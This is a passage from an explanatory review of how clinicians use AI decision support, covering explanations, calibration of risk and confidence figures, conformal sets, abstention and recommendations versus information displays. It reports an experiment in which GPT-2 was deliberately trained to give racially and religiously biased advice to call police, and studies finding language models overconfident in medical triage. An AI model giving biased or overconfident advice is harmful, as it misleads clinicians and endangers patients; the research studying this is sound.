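Recommendations came with no explanation, a placebo (a sentence saying only that the advice was based on diagnosis codes), four features of the patient's history, or relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people who can't sleep. Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
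|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians who saw wrong advice with a list of features scored significantly lower than they did without any advice, but the data don't establish that the features made them worse at catching errors. The 95% interval for wrong advice was 0.214 to 0.310 with features and 0.250 to 0.345 with no explanation, so the two overlap widely. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored highest if it came with the prescribing rules, but that may also be chance.

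Distrust of the software didn't make clinicians better at judging it. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with it tended to score lower and feel more confident.

In *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder*, an early report on the experiment, Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues (2019) suggested adding obstacles to make people stop and think. They acknowledged that this conflicts with the need for speed in much of medicine.

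### What clinicians ask for and what they use

Clinicians in the simulation rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. However, Nagendran and colleagues found no link between a doctor's rating of an explanation and how often the doctor looked at it.

Clinicians seldom open explanations that aren't shown automatically. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) describes an experiment in which 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They used the available explanations 9% of the time. They could still identify and ignore incorrect advice, and they took about as long with the software as without it.

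*How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, from CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, concludes that clinicians at the point of care put speed, clarity and trust ahead of technical detail. A doctor who is already sure that the advice is wrong has little to gain from reading the explanation. But so few people looked at the explanations that the experiment provides little evidence of how they affect those who read them. A doctor treating septic shock would presumably open them even less often.

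Clinicians ask for many things besides an account of how the software works. Doctors in the Imperial prescribing experiment rated evidence from randomised trials as more important than observational evidence when deciding whether to use such a system. Trust in the data also mattered in the follow-up to Darla and colleagues' 2026 survey of acute-care staff. Sivaraman and colleagues report that 11 of the 24 clinicians who worked with the AI Clinician wanted to examine the patient.

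Language models have made it easy to produce explanations that clinicians rate highly. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series*, Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues (2026) collected 109 evaluations from emergency medicine experts, who read explanations of patients' vital signs written by language models from 2025. Some explanations came from a single request and others from Vivaldi, a system in which the model plays several roles, including a doctor who proposes a diagnosis and a consultant who criticizes it.

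Vivaldi raised experts' ratings of the explanations' relevance and justification by about 7 to 10 points for models that don't reason at length before answering and for one specialized in medicine. It often made the explanations worse for models that do reason at length, with relevance falling by 14 points. The experts rated explanations but didn't decide whether to accept a treatment. A relevant, well-argued explanation could make bad advice more convincing as well as help a doctor understand good advice.

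In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how separate pieces of information, which they call reasoning cues, change a doctor's thinking. After observing six intensive care teams, they asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four difficult sepsis cases. The cues were based on the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, and included the current patient's unusual features, the risk under different treatment plans, and how often earlier doctors had chosen each plan.

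One patient had a history of heart valve disease, which can make giving fluid dangerous. Five doctors saw this flagged as unusual. Four of them looked for more information, found that a recent heart scan had shown no valve disease, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. By contrast, a list of the features that patients shared with similar cases had no visible influence on any doctor.

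Other cues influenced doctors by suggestion. For a patient who had probably received too much fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI. Some doctors also dropped a plan when they learned that few others had chosen it, although an unusual treatment isn't necessarily wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't measure whether the cues led to better decisions.

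### Do explanations give false reassurance?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that doctors should not rely on current explanations to judge advice about a single patient. An explanation may misrepresent what the program did. Even when it is accurate, someone still has to decide whether the program used the information sensibly, and people tend to assume that it reasoned as they would have. For instance, a heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the program, but not what the program detected there.

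The same thing could happen with the man's noradrenaline. If low blood pressure tops the list of factors, his doctor will probably find the list convincing, because low blood pressure is why she was considering a vasopressor. But low blood pressure might also top the list for a dangerous dose ten times higher.

The 2023 results from Sivaraman and colleagues fit this argument, because the feature chart raised clinicians' confidence although nobody could show that the advice was right. The researchers also report that their method gave simpler and more clinically sensible charts than the alternatives they tried. That is a reasonable aim for a display, but a chart may then look sensible because of the method that produced it, even if the program's advice is poor.

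However, the extra confidence didn't make those clinicians follow the advice more often, and the extra harm from features in the antidepressant experiment may have been due to chance. The evidence that explanations reassure people is therefore stronger than the evidence that this reassurance leads to wrong treatment. Nagendran and colleagues do cite an experiment outside medicine in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, even a poor one.

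Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend thorough testing instead of explanations, using patients from the developers' own hospital and from other hospitals. They therefore side with those who base trust on reliability rather than reasons, and their position has the same weakness at the bedside.

### Explanations that might work better

Some researchers would avoid misleading explanations by using interpretable models, which are programs simple enough for a person to read in full. One such program might have a single rule: if mean arterial pressure is below 65 after two litres of fluid, start noradrenaline at 0.1 and give another 500 ml, or 250 ml if the patient has heart failure. Doctors can read the rule itself, so they don't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent it. If a patient had been vomiting for two days, the doctor could see at once that the rule didn't take this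 into account.

But a readable rule may still be a bad one. If developers derive it from confounded records, a doctor can see that the threshold is 65 but can't tell that it should be 60. Programs also become harder to read as they grow. A doctor could print out the AI Clinician's 750 recommendations but couldn't check them at the bedside.

Explanations may be more useful for auditing, a use that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept. Developers can spend weeks examining explanations for thousands of patients. If a sepsis score turned out to depend mainly on orders for blood cultures, they could remove that input and measure how much worse the score performed. A doctor with one patient can't run such a test, but she could show the developers where to look by reporting that a factor makes no sense.

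At the bedside, the most promising explanations are those a doctor can check quickly. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations rarely improve decisions unless they help people verify the answer. In a few minutes, a doctor can check some of the facts and assumptions behind a noradrenaline dose of 0.1, but not whether it is the best dose. The flag about heart valve disease was useful because the doctors could compare it with a recent scan. Gabrielli and colleagues describe how Vivaldi runs its calculations as code and keeps the code for later inspection. Its users could confirm a mean arterial pressure of 54 from a reading of 78/42 with simple arithmetic.

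Sometimes the doctor can also test an assumption behind the advice by examining the patient. Raising a patient's legs sends blood back towards the heart, and the response shows within minutes whether more fluid is likely to help. One clinician interviewed by Sivaraman and colleagues would use this test and an ultrasound scan to settle a disagreement with the software about fluid. An explanation could prompt such a test with a line such as "This advice assumes that he will respond to fluid, which nobody has checked." The line would take seconds to read and would make the basis of the advice easier to review, which also matters to regulators.

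To find out whether explanations like this help doctors catch errors, researchers would have to vary both the advice and the explanation. Nagendran and colleagues propose six conditions, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. The experiment would have to be large. Doctors in the simulation let through 17% of the unsafe doses. To have an 80% chance of detecting whether a good explanation halved that rate, researchers would need about 240 decisions on unsafe doses with the explanation and 240 without it, compared with 76 in the whole simulation. They would also need to put the doctors under time pressure.

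## What should a stated probability mean, and does showing it help?

A doctor can take in a probability much faster than an explanation. If the screen shows a 30% risk of death for the man with pneumonia, or 90% confidence in a dose, she can read the number in a second. But she can't tell from the number alone whether 30% of patients like him really die, so someone has to have checked that beforehand on many patients.

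### What calibration means

A program is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For every probability p that it gives:

share of patients who have the event, among those given probability p = p

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this moderate calibration. A weaker version compares only the average stated risk with the overall rate, so overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others. A stronger version, which they regard as utopian, requires the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics. Even a well-calibrated 30% is therefore the rate among all patients given that number, and the man may differ from most of them.

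Suppose a program estimates each feverish patient's chance of having a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics, and researchers later find out which patients had one. The figures are invented.

| Stated probability | Patients | Had an infection | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 16 | 4% | 1 point |
| 15% | 300 | 18 | 6% | 9 points |
| 40% | 200 | 70 | 35% | 5 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |

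A calibration curve plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed share up the side. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. All four points here fall below it, so the program overestimates the risk throughout. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share, weighted by the share of patients at each point. Here it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.1 percentage points, which researchers usually write as 0.051.

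Another summary is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. They also cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. The invented table has 174 infections, so it would not meet that minimum.

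Calibration differs from accuracy, which is how often a yes-or-no answer is right, and from ranking ability, which is how often a patient with the event gets a higher number than a patient without it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so poor calibration and poor ranking both raise it. The next table compares the program with two altered versions.

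| Program | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy with a 50% cut-off | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.051 | 84% | 87% | 0.103 |
| Every probability divided by ten | 0.152 | 84% | 83% | 0.158 |
| 17.4% for everyone | 0 | 50% | 83% | 0.144 |

Dividing every predicted probability by ten makes the predictions dangerously low but doesn't change how the patients are ranked. Giving every patient the average probability of infection produces perfect calibration but no information about who is infected. A developer who reports only ranking or only calibration may be hiding a serious fault.

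### When a probability should change the treatment

Suppose withholding antibiotics from a patient who needs them is nine times as bad as giving them to one who doesn't. If the chance of infection is p, withholding them has an expected harm of 9 × p, and giving them has an expected harm of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 10%, so the doctor should treat above 10% and wait below it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) applies the same arithmetic to prostate biopsies.

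A doctor who trusts the program's number will treat all 300 patients whom it gave a 15% chance of infection, because 15% is above the threshold. Their true rate is 6%, so 282 of them get antibiotics they don't need, which counts as 282 units of harm. Treating none of them would have left 18 without antibiotics they needed, which counts as 18 × 9 = 162 units. The gap between the stated and true rates was slightly larger for the patients at 80%, but it did no harm, because their true rate of 70% is also far above the threshold. An error matters most when it moves a patient across the threshold, and the calibration error doesn't show whether that happens.

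Vickers and colleagues measure the consequences with net benefit, which is the number of patients treated correctly minus the number treated needlessly, with the second number weighted by the odds at the threshold. The odds here are 1 to 9, so treating everyone above 10% gives 158 − 442 ÷ 9, or about 109 per 1,000 patients. If the program had shown 6% instead of 15%, the net benefit would have been about 122.

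QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two British models for predicting heart disease and stroke, ranked 2 million patients by risk almost equally well, at 77.1% and 77.6%. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

The right threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% it prevents as many heart attacks as it causes side effects. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A probability is therefore of little use to a doctor who doesn't know which treatment it is meant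 for.

### The risk of dying and the benefit of treatment

The man's doctor needs to know how much a vasopressor would change his risk of death, and she can't learn that from a calibrated estimate of the risk. In this invented example, a program correctly gives all 200 patients a 30% risk of death under usual care.

| | Died under usual care | Died with an early vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak heart | 30 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
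| Normal heart | 30 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

The stated risk is the same for both groups, but the drug saves eight patients in the first and kills three in the second. Doctors often give more treatment to patients at higher risk. But evidence that these patients benefit more is often lacking, as Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*.

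Some programs predict the benefit itself, including one for oxygen targets in intensive care. Such a program is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted benefit of z:

death rate without the treatment − death rate with it = z

This doesn't guarantee a useful prediction either. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) notes that a program can be well calibrated while predicting the same effect for everyone. In the example, that effect would be a benefit of 2.5 percentage points, which is correct on average but hides the harm to people with normal hearts.

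A predicted benefit is much harder to check than a predicted risk, because nobody sees how the same patient fares on both treatments. Confounding distorts comparisons in past records, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues use data from randomised trials. They order patients from the smallest predicted benefit to the largest and track the running total of the prediction errors, which should stay near zero if the predictions are calibrated.

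A benefit is also a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Researchers could estimate a 30% risk to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 900 patients. Estimating a three-point benefit with the same margin, which is as large as the benefit itself, would take a trial of about 3,500. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 31,000. They would need that many patients at each level of predicted benefit they wanted to check. With less data, models can predict effects that don't exist. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) found that, in small and medium-sized simulated trials, some models predicted harm for a group of patients whom the treatment didn't harm.

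The 25% threshold for a red flag in Dead-end Discovery is hard to verify because it refers to the risk under the best possible care, which few patients receive.

Even a predicted risk becomes harder to check once doctors act on it. If they respond to a 30% risk with excellent treatment and only 15% of the patients die, a useful program looks badly calibrated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that some models lead doctors to choose worse treatments and still look accurate afterwards, because those treatments bring about the predicted outcomes.

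### Why probabilities stop being right

A program calibrated where its developers built it may not be calibrated elsewhere. If they used records from a university hospital where sepsis is common, its estimates will tend to be too high in a small hospital where sepsis is rare. Differences in laboratory equipment can have a similar effect. Programs that are too complex for their data give estimates that are too extreme, because they have learned coincidences in the original records.

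Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The researchers looked for the cutoff score, from 0 to 100, that would identify 60% of the patients with sepsis.

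| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would cause concern at Michigan but is well below the cut-off at Emory. Anyone who read the scores as percentages would also overestimate the risk, since only 20% of the MetroHealth patients who reached a score of 35 had sepsis. Yet the new version ranks patients well. A patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it 82% to 92% of the time, and 80% to 90% of the time when the researchers counted only scores recorded before clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis. That is a clear improvement on the first version, which seemed barely better than chance when judged on scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture.

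Calibration can also worsen over time. If a hospital gets better at treating sepsis, a program trained on older records will overestimate the risk of death. Van Calster and colleagues recommend monitoring programs locally and updating them, but this is uncommon. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* notes that few studies check how programs perform after hospitals start using them. Many programs aren't tested on outside data before hospitals use them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of programs that predict outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis, found that fewer than half of the studies had used outside data.

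A stated probability can be right for patients overall but badly wrong for one group. Suppose a program gives 100 patients a 20% chance of sepsis, and 20 of them have it. Of the 25 who take beta-blockers, nine have sepsis (36%), compared with 11 of the other 75 (15%). To find such errors, developers have to draw a separate calibration curve for each group, but small groups seldom contain enough patients for a reliable curve.

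### How well language models judge their own answers

When a language model gives a confidence of 90%, the figure usually means the chance that its answer is correct, not the patient's risk. For example, a model could be 90% confident that noradrenaline is the right drug for a man who will probably die even with it.

The simplest way to get such a number is to ask the model for it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models from 2025 or earlier 2,000 medical exam questions, then asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The average calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate but the second worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. The error also varied about threefold between medical specialties.

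Results from emergency departments are worse. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. The models assigned each patient one of five levels of urgency. Most were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.099 to 0.355, and the output varied substantially in 23% of cases when the researchers repeated the request. However, the researchers judged answers against the triage nurse's decision, and nurses can also be wrong.

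In September 2026, *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues) tested five models on 135 decisions about whether patients needed urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care or more questions. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.133 to 0.317. A baseline that ignored the patient and always gave the usual frequency of each answer had an error of 0.009 but was useless for choosing care. The researchers turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning to get quick replies, so these results may understate what the models can do with more time.

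Not all models are overconfident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that, on written triage cases, all but the smallest models were right at least 97% of the time and slightly underconfident. One very small model had a calibration error of only 0.025 on a yes-or-no question about whether the patient needed immediate care. It achieved this by answering no in 85% of cases, and it missed two-thirds of the life-threatening emergencies.

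A model's stated confidence may also be unreliable when a case is confusing. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was underconfident overall, but when a patient's features pointed to both Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was right only 44% of the time with an average confidence of 73%. There were only nine such trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

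Developers can correct much of the average error in stated confidence. If past answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right 70% of the time, the software can show 70% instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that such a correction cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Developers can also use the probabilities the model calculates while choosing its words, which *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found to be better calibrated than stated confidence. Neither method helps if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. A correction based on exam questions may also be wrong for patients in shock.

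### Ranges, sets of options and abstaining

Software can show a range as well as a single number. If 3 of 10 similar patients died, the death rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. If 300 of 1,000 died, the interval is about 27% to 33%. A doctor can see from the wider interval that the estimate is based on few patients. But neither interval accounts for confounding or for use at a hospital other than the one that supplied the data, so a narrow interval can still be wrong.

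Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Suppose software predicts which treatment specialists would give a stroke patient: a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot, or standard medical treatment. The developers take 99 past cases that they didn't use for training and note the probability the software gave to the specialists' choice in each. In 90 of the 99, that probability was at least 15%. For each new patient, the software then shows every option with a probability of at least 15%.

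| | Clot removal | Clot-dissolving drug | Standard treatment | Set shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Clot removal |
| Patient B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Clot removal or drug |

If new patients resemble past ones, the set will contain the specialists' choice at least 90% of the time, even if the program's probabilities are poorly calibrated. That rate is an average over all patients, so the set can miss the specialists' choice more often for the sickest. The specialists' choice also may not be the treatment that works best. Developers couldn't build reliable sets for septic shock, because the right dose in past cases is unknown.

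Software can easily meet a 90% guarantee, meaning that the options it shows include the right one 90% of the time, by showing more options. But a doctor who is shown all three stroke treatments learns only that the software can't help her choose. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that, on medical exam questions, the guarantee held in every setting, but the sets of answers were informative only when the underlying model was accurate.

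The third approach is to abstain, which means giving no advice when confidence is low. Suppose software answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. If it answered only the 60 in which it is most confident, it might get 56 right, which would cut the error rate from 20% to 7%. But it would withhold 24 correct answers along with 16 wrong ones. Some systems pass uncertain cases to another program, as *ConfTriage* (2026) does with suspicious spots on the lung.

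Models may fail to identify decisions that need more information. In the study by You and colleagues, 37 of the 135 decisions did, and none of the five models identified more than ten of them. When the researchers separately asked Jev, a model built to output probabilities, whether it had enough information, it flagged 36 of the 37. However, it also flagged 54 of the 98 cases that already had enough. In an emergency, so many unnecessary questions could do more harm than the necessary ones prevent.

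Abstaining also leaves the hardest cases to the doctor, possibly when she has the least time. When the model abstains, the screen should show "not enough data to assess this treatment", so that she doesn't mistake a blank result for approval.

### Do clinicians use this information well?

There is little evidence on whether showing clinicians the software's certainty helps them. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, and found only two that tested this. In one, about diagnosing heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart, showing the certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the software was highly certain, which may reflect automation bias. In the other, about chest X-rays, explanations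 of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

Experts can still accept wrong answers when they are shown how uncertain a prediction is. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells after seeing a program's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with 12 of 30 wrong predictions, some of which had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. The study had no comparison without scores, and five people are too few to show how common the problem is.

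The format may matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment in which people relied on the software more appropriately when it expressed uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 similar cases". Ranges seem less popular. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses, who responded negatively to simple ranges because they found them unclear and of limited clinical value. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the tool if the range were smaller, but developers could meet that preference by making the ranges narrower than the data justify.

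The best evidence on sets of options comes from outside medicine. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were given either conformal sets, which grow when the program's prediction is less certain, or fixed-size sets with the same guarantee. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. But a set doesn't show which of its options is most likely, and it is unclear how someone should best use one (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). A hurried doctor might pick the treatment she already preferred if it appears in the set.

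### Why calibration alone may not be enough

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can lead a sensible doctor to the wrong decision. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational doctor never becomes less willing to treat when either her own confidence or the software's goes up. It proves that in some situations no rule of this kind gives the best results, even though the software is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a reasonable guide.

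In an invented example, the software estimates the chance that a patient needs a vasopressor, and the doctor has her own opinion.

| | Software shows 20% | Software shows 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor leans towards a vasopressor | 8 of 10 needed it (80%) | 27 of 60 needed it (45%) |
| Doctor leans against | 12 of 90 needed it (13%) | 13 of 40 needed it (33%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

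The bottom row shows that the software is perfectly calibrated. At 20%, the doctor leans towards treatment only if she has noticed something the software didn't use, such as mottled skin, and she is usually right. At 40%, she is mostly reacting to low blood pressure, which the software has already counted, so her opinion adds little.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should treat when the probability is above 50%, which means treating only the ten patients in the top left cell. She would then make 54 mistakes in 200 patients. But she would have to treat at a stated 20% and not at a stated 40% when her own opinion is the same, and she has no reason to suspect that she should. If she always takes a higher stated number as a stronger reason to treat, she will make at least 60 mistakes.

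Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the software separately for each level of confidence of the person using it. The doctor would first enter which way she leans, and the software would then show 80%, 45%, 33% or 13%. The best rule would be to treat whenever the number is above 50%. They prove that whenever the software is calibrated this way, some rule that a rational person could follow gives the best results, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the doctor will find that rule.

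Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested the idea on 703 people playing a card game, in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a random card from the pile was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing a program's probability. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated program. The researchers chose the visible cards so that the players' own confidence matched the program's well in two groups and poorly in the third. Players who started with the worse guess switched to the better one more often in the two well-matched groups than in the third, by at least 15 percentage points.

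These groups saw different cards, which may explain part of the gap. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the poorly matched group's cards and adjusted the program's probabilities to fit earlier players' confidence. This improved final guesses by only about two percentage points. To make the same adjustment for septic shock, developers would need records of how confident doctors were before they saw the advice, for thousands of patients. Each doctor would also have to enter her own judgement before seeing the advice, while the patient waited.

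## Do clinicians decide better with a recommendation or with information alone?

A doctor who sees a well-calibrated risk estimate still has to decide what to do about it. Software could recommend a treatment, advise against one, or just present the patient's data clearly. Some researchers expected the less prescriptive forms to lead to better decisions, because a doctor who isn't given an answer has to work one out. Three experiments with clinicians bear on this idea, and their results seem to conflict.

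In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) distinguished advice to choose an option, advice to reject one, information about the options, and advice on how to decide. According to *The Psychologist*, people generally preferred information about the options, but they also liked direct recommendations in some circumstances, such as when they had asked an expert for one.

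Emergency doctors may be keener on recommendations. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians about software for treating injured children, 17 wanted it to state the recommended treatment. In a separate interview, one physician complained that a "medium risk" label would not answer the main question: "is it recommended, or is it not?"

### Biased recommendations and biased flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommendations with descriptive flags. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought he might become violent, call the police.

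The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. If participants called the police more often for the African-American version of the same man, his race must have influenced them. The researchers could detect this without knowing which choice was right, but without knowing that, they couldn't measure how often participants sent the right help.

One group had no advice, and the others had advice from a biased or unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. Training on just 2,000 short example sentences was enough to make the biased version suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of the participants given advice saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw a flag saying that the model had found a risk of violence, or no flag if its output favoured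 medical help.

The table shows the clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means the man's identity made no difference.

| | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American compared with white | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

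An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians would call the police for 30% of the white men, they would call the police for about 40% of otherwise identical African-American men. Clinical expertise gave little protection, since the corresponding ratios for non-experts who saw biased recommendations were 1.55 and 1.72.

The flags produced no significant bias, but the interval for African-American men runs up to 1.65, so they may have had some effect. The evidence is clearer that clinicians followed the biased model's flags less than its recommendations. Their odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the model recommended it and 0.87 times as high when it showed a flag instead, and the two intervals don't overlap.

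Ignoring advice helps only when the advice is bad. With the unbiased model, the ratio was 2.74 for recommendations and 1.57 for flags, so clinicians still took some notice of the flags, though they may have given them less weight than recommendations. Adam and colleagues don't know why clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. They suggest the biased model flagged so many men that clinicians found it unreasonable.

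The paper's title mentions emergencies, but participants had no time limit. The researchers also excluded anyone who finished the survey in less than five minutes, which is under 38 seconds per call. This was a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it may also have removed people who decided as fast as a real emergency would require. The flags described the patient rather than warning against a treatment, so the results don't show whether a warning such as "avoid another litre of fluid" would be safer than a recommended dose.

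### Adding a recommendation when time is short

Mastrianni and colleagues did set a time limit. They recruited 35 clinicians from six health systems, most of them surgeons or emergency doctors. The clinicians listened to reports on 12 injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether each needed brain surgery. The researchers based the reports on real patients and chose borderline cases, where advice might matter most. For each child, the clinicians had the length of the report, about 90 seconds on average, plus 30 seconds, timed by a countdown clock.

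For three children, the clinicians had no software. For another three, a display showed each finding as the report mentioned it and highlighted abnormal results. For the remaining six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the software so they could control its mistakes. They gave each clinician 12 recommendations, three of them wrong, for an accuracy of 75%.

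Clinicians were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the improvement was smaller and could have been chance (1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). Clinicians also did better with information and recommendations than with information alone, but that difference could have been chance too (1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the recommendations may have added nothing.

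The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. About half of the first answers came after the ambulance report and first vital signs but before the physical examination findings. Clinicians later changed only 11% of their first answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, clinicians had moved on to the next child before the recommendation appeared. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

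| Support | Final answer given during the report | Final answer given after the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% right | 55% right |
| Information | 55% right | 65% right |
| Information and recommendations | 64% right | 68% right |

In the bottom row, clinicians who answered during the report, before seeing a recommendation, were right 64% of the time. Up to that point their display was the same as the information-only display, with which clinicians were right 55% of the time. The recommendations can't have produced those early answers, so chance or differences between the cases may explain part of the apparent benefit.

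Clinicians were also about as accurate with wrong recommendations as with right ones, which would be surprising if the recommendations had strongly influenced them. Following every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time, more often than they were with any display. The experiment gives good evidence that the whole package helped, but much weaker evidence that the recommendations themselves did.

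Opinions about the recommendations were split. Eighteen participants said they had considered them and 12 said they had ignored them. One surgeon objected that many of these decisions depend on values, and wanted to know whose recommendations the software had learned from. A junior surgeon thought it might be harder to go against the software in real life, because she would assume that it had learned from the best standard of care. (The software in the experiment had learned from nobody.)

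### Can information mislead too?

Participants in the trauma experiment worried less about the information display, and one called it "pretty objective". But somebody has to choose which findings the display includes and highlights. It showed which findings were abnormal, but not which important ones were still missing. A doctor could see no abnormal results and not realise that nobody had yet examined the child's abdomen.

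An experiment in aviation shows how highlighting can influence experts. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to choose a diversion airport in a flight simulator, using one of four versions of a support system. In one scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the system favoured Hanover, without accounting for the many other planes that would also divert there. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

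| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations after the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights throughout the flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

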